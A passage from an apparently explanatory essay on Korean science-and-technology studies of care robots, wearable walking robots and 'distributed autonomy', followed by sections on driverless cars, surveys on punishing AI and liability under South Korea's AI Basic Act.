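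Privacy gets little attention in the article, even though the network works by letting several people watch one person. In the account of the visit to Gye-Hak, nobody asks her whether she wants her son to see her movements. She may well have been happy about it, but an older person might want a pill reminder without sharing a record of her day with her family and a company. A welfare office could easily ask about the reminder and the sharing separately.

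### If the doll could hold a conversation

More recent research offers better evidence of affection than of health benefits. In *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, Jung and Kim (2026) analyse the emotional language of seven people who had lived alone with Hyodol for at least five months. Users called it a companion or a family member, and Jung and Kim conclude that emotional communication with it helps to reduce depression and isolation. A study of seven users with no comparison group can't establish that. The participants also had no family nearby and no pets, so they were probably more likely than most to become attached. The details about them come from a 2022 study, so the article is weaker evidence about the latest robots than readers might expect from its date. Jung and Kim also raise the risks of dependency and intrusive data collection, which Shin and Jeon say little about.

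Jung and Kim call Hyodol's conversations "spontaneous" in one place and its style "scripted" in another, so their article does not establish that current models converse. The technology to do so certainly exists. In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues studied a robot that used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a French hospital's geriatric unit.

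Part of the finding would change if Hyodol had such a model. The robot could ask Sun-Oak about her brother's college without a visitor to keep the exchange going. It could also respond to a red mark by asking the user whether she was all right, and if she answered clearly, the caregiver would not need to call. A Silbot that could rephrase its own instructions would need less help from the instructor. Much of the mediators' work in these studies made up for machines that could not listen, and they should have less of it to do as the machines improve.

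People would still have to go to the house if the user didn't answer, pay for the connection in the third year, and decide who may read what a lonely person tells a doll at night. Conversation would make that last decision harder, because the record would contain much more than movements and button presses. It could also bring a message like the pigeon feeder's to a caregiver within minutes, if one was on duty.

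Hanbyul Jeong, who observed robots with Shin and Jeon for the 2018 article, later worked with Jeon on a study of online coding courses, where there were no robots or frail users. Published in 2024, it examines whether coding education can go completely online, and covers time, work and relationships in the courses. Coding is a demanding test of the idea of mediators because software can take over much of a tutor's explaining. A computer can run a student's program and show at once whether it works, and AI can now explain the mistake. When a tutor notices that a student has stopped logging in and persuades them to come back, the work is closer to what Hyodol's caregivers do.

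## Who acts and who answers when a machine is called autonomous

In November 2021 Miryang Kang, Heesun Shin and Jeon published an article in a Korean STS journal under the title *Jayul bohaengche* (자율보행체), roughly "autonomous walking body". The phrase sounds much like *jayul juhaengcha*, the everyday Korean term for a self-driving car, in which "autonomous" describes the vehicle. The subtitle, as KAIST lists it, instead describes autonomy as something humans and robots generate and distribute together. In this idea of distributed autonomy, a person and a machine produce and share the ability to act, so it is not a property of the machine alone.

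Kim, Anthis and Sebo write in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that robotics researchers rarely discuss autonomy beyond the degree to which a robot operates without human intervention. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007) contrasts this technical sense, the independent performance of tasks, with the philosophical one, which concerns the capacity to choose one's own goals. A robot vacuum cleaner that never gets stuck is highly autonomous in the technical sense but not in the philosophical sense, because it didn't choose the goal of cleaning the floor.

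Neither sense fits a walking robot very well. A paralysed wearer can choose to go to the window but needs the robot, which has no reason of its own to go there, to move their legs. Oddly, the technical measure counts the robot as less autonomous whenever the wearer directs it, because a human has intervened, even though a robot that ignored its wearer's directions would be much worse.

### One walk

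Kang had already written a master's thesis on these robots under Jeon's supervision. For *Neither human nor robotic* (Kang, 2020), Kang observed a South Korean team of engineers, physical therapists and paraplegic people from September 2019 to March 2020, as they prepared for the Cybathlon, the contest that Jeon had compared with the AlphaGo match. The team was probably Kyoungchul Kong's at KAIST. Yi (2020) reports in *Engineering professor, doctor jointly develop robot for paraplegic* that Kong and Rha Dong-wook, a hospital doctor, developed the team's robot, the WalkON Suit 4, and that Kim Byeong-wook and Lee Joo-hyun would wear it in the contest.

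Suppose someone wearing a robot of this general kind wants to cross a room. Another person first has to help them put it on, because conventional models are bulky and carry their main systems on the back, according to the KAIST College of Engineering. The wearer decides when to set off and where to go. Motors then move the legs, using programs that engineers wrote and tested beforehand, while the wearer balances with crutches. If the step feels wrong, the wearer, an engineer and a therapist may all have to change something before the next attempt.

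Most of this work happens before the walk that an audience sees. Kang describes four "modes of walking" that the team combined: algorithmic, air, model and collective walking. Engineers, therapists, wearers and robots performed these alone or together, through programming, simulation and training. They then fine-tuned each pairing of person and robot, partly with their own hands and feet, until the two moved together smoothly. Each wearer ended up with an individual way of walking that they had not had before their paralysis.

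The contest results are consistent with this. KAIST reports that Kim finished the six tasks, which included stairs, slopes and rough ground, in 3 minutes 47 seconds and won gold, while Lee took 5 minutes 51 seconds and won bronze. If both wore the WalkON Suit 4, as planned, the robot's specifications can't explain the two-minute gap. It could have come from the wearers' bodies, their training or the tuning, and we can't separate these using race times alone.

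Kang calls the result "humatic walking", a combination of human and robotic walking, and argues that it is a new way of walking rather than an imperfect copy of normal walking. Kang is trying to get past an existing disagreement about the robots. Engineering articles and publicity present them as a way for paraplegic people to leave their wheelchairs and walk again. Disability scholars criticise that promise as a technological fix that treats disability as a bodily fault for a device to repair.

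The new description helps with the first position, since a wearer who walks slowly and with crutches no longer counts as a failed pedestrian. It is a weaker answer to the critics, who could accept everything Kang observed about how the team produced a walk and still ask why the money should go to walking when a lift or a ramp would help every wheelchair user in a building.

### What sharing autonomy means

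The Asia Business Daily's *Considering Robots and Humans as 'One' System... Optimizing Interaction*, a 2024 report on KAIST engineers' research, also presents wearable robots as a leading example of people and robots jointly producing a single movement. The engineers find it difficult to make a robot adjust to each person, because people behave differently. Treating the two as one system makes sense for improving performance, but it is riskier for assigning responsibility, because only the person can be injured.

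A philosopher might object that "distributed autonomy" confuses help with self-government. Crutches also help a person walk, but nobody says they share in that person's autonomy. On this view, only the wearer is autonomous, and the robot, therapist and engineers help the wearer exercise that autonomy.

That seems right about goals. But which choices the wearer can carry out depends on other people. Someone who decides to go out needs a person available to put the robot on them, and engineers who have prepared it for the slope outside. It is therefore reasonable to call the ability to act "distributed", provided the word doesn't suggest that the robot has wishes of its own.

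The division of work between people and machine can also change. In October 2024 KAIST announced the WalkON Suit F1, which walks to the user and can be put on without a helper. Kim Seung-hwan, a paraplegic member of the team that built it, demonstrated the prototype for The Korea Times (2024). The suit weighs 50 kilograms and has twelve motors. Kim walked in it at 3.2 kilometres an hour, climbed a flight of stairs and stepped sideways into a bench. The suit also balances itself, so the user doesn't need crutches and has both hands free.

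This is a substantial gain in independence. The machine does more, and Kim no longer has to wait for a helper or hold on to crutches. The technical measure covers only the robot's increased autonomy, but Kim's increased autonomy is more important. Kim still depends on engineers and whoever maintains the robot, but it is easier to plan a day around a repair schedule than to need another person on every outing.

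### Cars that drive themselves

Jeon has also written about people and machines for general readers, in the essay collections 사람의 자리 ("The place of people", 2019) and 로봇의 자리 ("The place of robots", 2021). *Jari*, the word for "place", can also mean a job or a seat, and in a car the place most obviously in dispute is the driver's seat.

When the second collection came out, many Koreans who followed the industry doubted that the driver's seat would soon be empty. Daum's *Why self-driving cars won't be on roads anytime soon* reported that speakers at a June 2021 forum held by the Korea Insurance Research Institute and Seoul National University's business school were sceptical about the technology. Liability for accidents was also unsettled.

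Driverless services have since shown that the cars can work. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week. Its own published analyses, covering more than 100 million driverless miles, show far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have over the same distance. In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but the cars continued to run on city streets.

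Kang, Shin and Jeon's idea applies less well to these cars than to a walking robot. The passenger only chooses the destination, so nothing corresponds to the robot's wearer leaning on crutches. An STS researcher could list the remote staff, mechanics and mapmakers behind each ride, but the car would still be driving itself, and its safety record would be just as impressive.

The freeway episode shows how much a driverless car relies on people outside it. A patrol officer who blocks a lane expects drivers to understand why, and a road crew expects them to respect a closure. When a driverless car fails to respond properly, the officer has no driver to reason with, and the people who can correct the fault work for a company elsewhere. California's regulator could intervene in a cruder but effective way, by withdrawing permission.

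### Punishing a machine

Gabriel Lima, Meeyoung Cha, Jeon and Kyungsin Park studied people's desire to punish autonomous machines that cause harm in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Across two studies with 3,559 participants, people wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. They were unwilling to grant the agents assets or physical independence, the two things that would make legal punishment possible.

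A court can't fine something that owns nothing or confine something that has no freedom to lose. The conflict in the title is therefore that participants wanted a punishment but rejected the conditions it requires and expected it to fail.

The people who wanted a robot punished may have been less confused than this makes them sound. They might mainly have wanted an official statement that a wrong took place, or suspected that the robot's maker would otherwise go unpunished. Remedies such as a public finding of fault and a payment from the company would address those concerns better than punishing the robot.

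The team's earlier paper, *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), examined whether people would protect machines. The European Parliament had suggested that the most advanced robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". The researchers asked 1,270 online participants for their first impressions of eleven possible rights, then tested whether correcting common misconceptions changed their minds. Most participants opposed the rights, except protection from cruel treatment, which they favoured. They became more positive after reading about other nonhuman entities that hold rights or reading statements that refuted myths about the proposal. A sample of 164 people, chosen to better represent the American public, gave similar answers.

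Opinions that change after people read a short text are a weak basis for legislation, since whoever writes the text can influence the answer. The American sample also can't establish what Koreans think. Both papers are team projects that use survey experiments, unlike Jeon's fieldwork. The user who comforted her Hyodol after its nightmare probably had a more complicated view of cruelty to robots than a rating scale would capture.

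In their 2023 paper *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Cha examined blame for designers, users and the AI system separately, in three studies with 1,153 participants. When participants considered an outcome more unfair or harmful, they blamed designers and users more, but their blame of the system hardly changed. How much they blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought it was suitable to blame a machine at all. Making the system explainable had no effect on how they assigned blame.

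In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, participants judged imaginary accidents in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. If only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both made errors, they blamed the machine less. Juries with the same tendency could be too lenient towards manufacturers in cases of shared control.

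### Questions for AI governance

These studies suggest that before a government approves or buys an autonomous system, it should find out who does the work that goes unnoticed when it is called autonomous, such as the caregivers who check Hyodol's false alarms. The government should also know who can stop or correct the system, and whether that person has the time and authority to do so. It has to settle who answers for harm. And it should ask who decided a machine was needed, since the maker, the buyer and the user may want different things.

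South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, addresses some of these questions. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, transport, hiring and lending. Providers of high-impact systems must also manage risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and, as far as technically possible, explain the main criteria behind a result. The Act therefore deals most directly with intervention. It leaves the question of who compensates an injured person to other laws, and it does not require a company to count the caregivers or remote operators on whom a system depends. On need, it calls only for providers to make an effort to assess effects on basic rights, and for public bodies to give preference to products with such an assessment.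 A welfare office could follow that rule without considering whether to pay for more visits instead of a robot. The largest fine is 30 million won, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Lawyers have good reason to be wary of distributed autonomy. If a wearer, a therapist, several engineers and a robot all produce a walk that ends in a fall, each person can blame the others, and the robot's manufacturer might use the same argument to defend itself in court.

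A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that the worry is realistic. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to predict her path. Uber had the car's built-in emergency braking turned off whenever its own software was driving, and the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. American investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and faulted Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

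In Tempe, the investigators traced the crash to a whole organisation, but the person in the seat received the criminal penalty. Knowles and Jeon recommended a similar division of labour after the *Sewol* sinking, with one body asking how a disaster became possible and another asking who broke the law. Tracing everyone's part in a disaster doesn't guarantee that the powerful participants are punished, but without it the case against Uber's procedures would have been much harder to see.

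Even when several parties share an action, the law can hold one of them liable for all of the harm. Under South Korea's Civil Act, people who jointly cause harm are jointly liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. For cars with automated driving, a 2020 change to the accident compensation law kept the duty to pay victims with the person who operates the car, in practice through an insurer. Victims therefore don't have to wait while experts work out what the software did. A special committee investigates the accident, and the insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame.

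The fieldwork can help later, when somebody has to divide liability, by suggesting how to ask what each participant knew, what they could change and who had put them in that position. An engineer who could have altered the robot's step is in a different position from a therapist who noticed a problem but could not correct it. Distributed autonomy provides no formula for weighing these contributions, so legislators and courts still have to choose one.

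The F1 makes that choice more pressing. If someone falls while wearing a conventional walking robot, the helper who put it on them may be nearby and can describe what happened. Someone who puts on an F1 alone could fall with nobody there to see it, leaving only the robot's records as evidence, and the manufacturer might be the only party able to read them.
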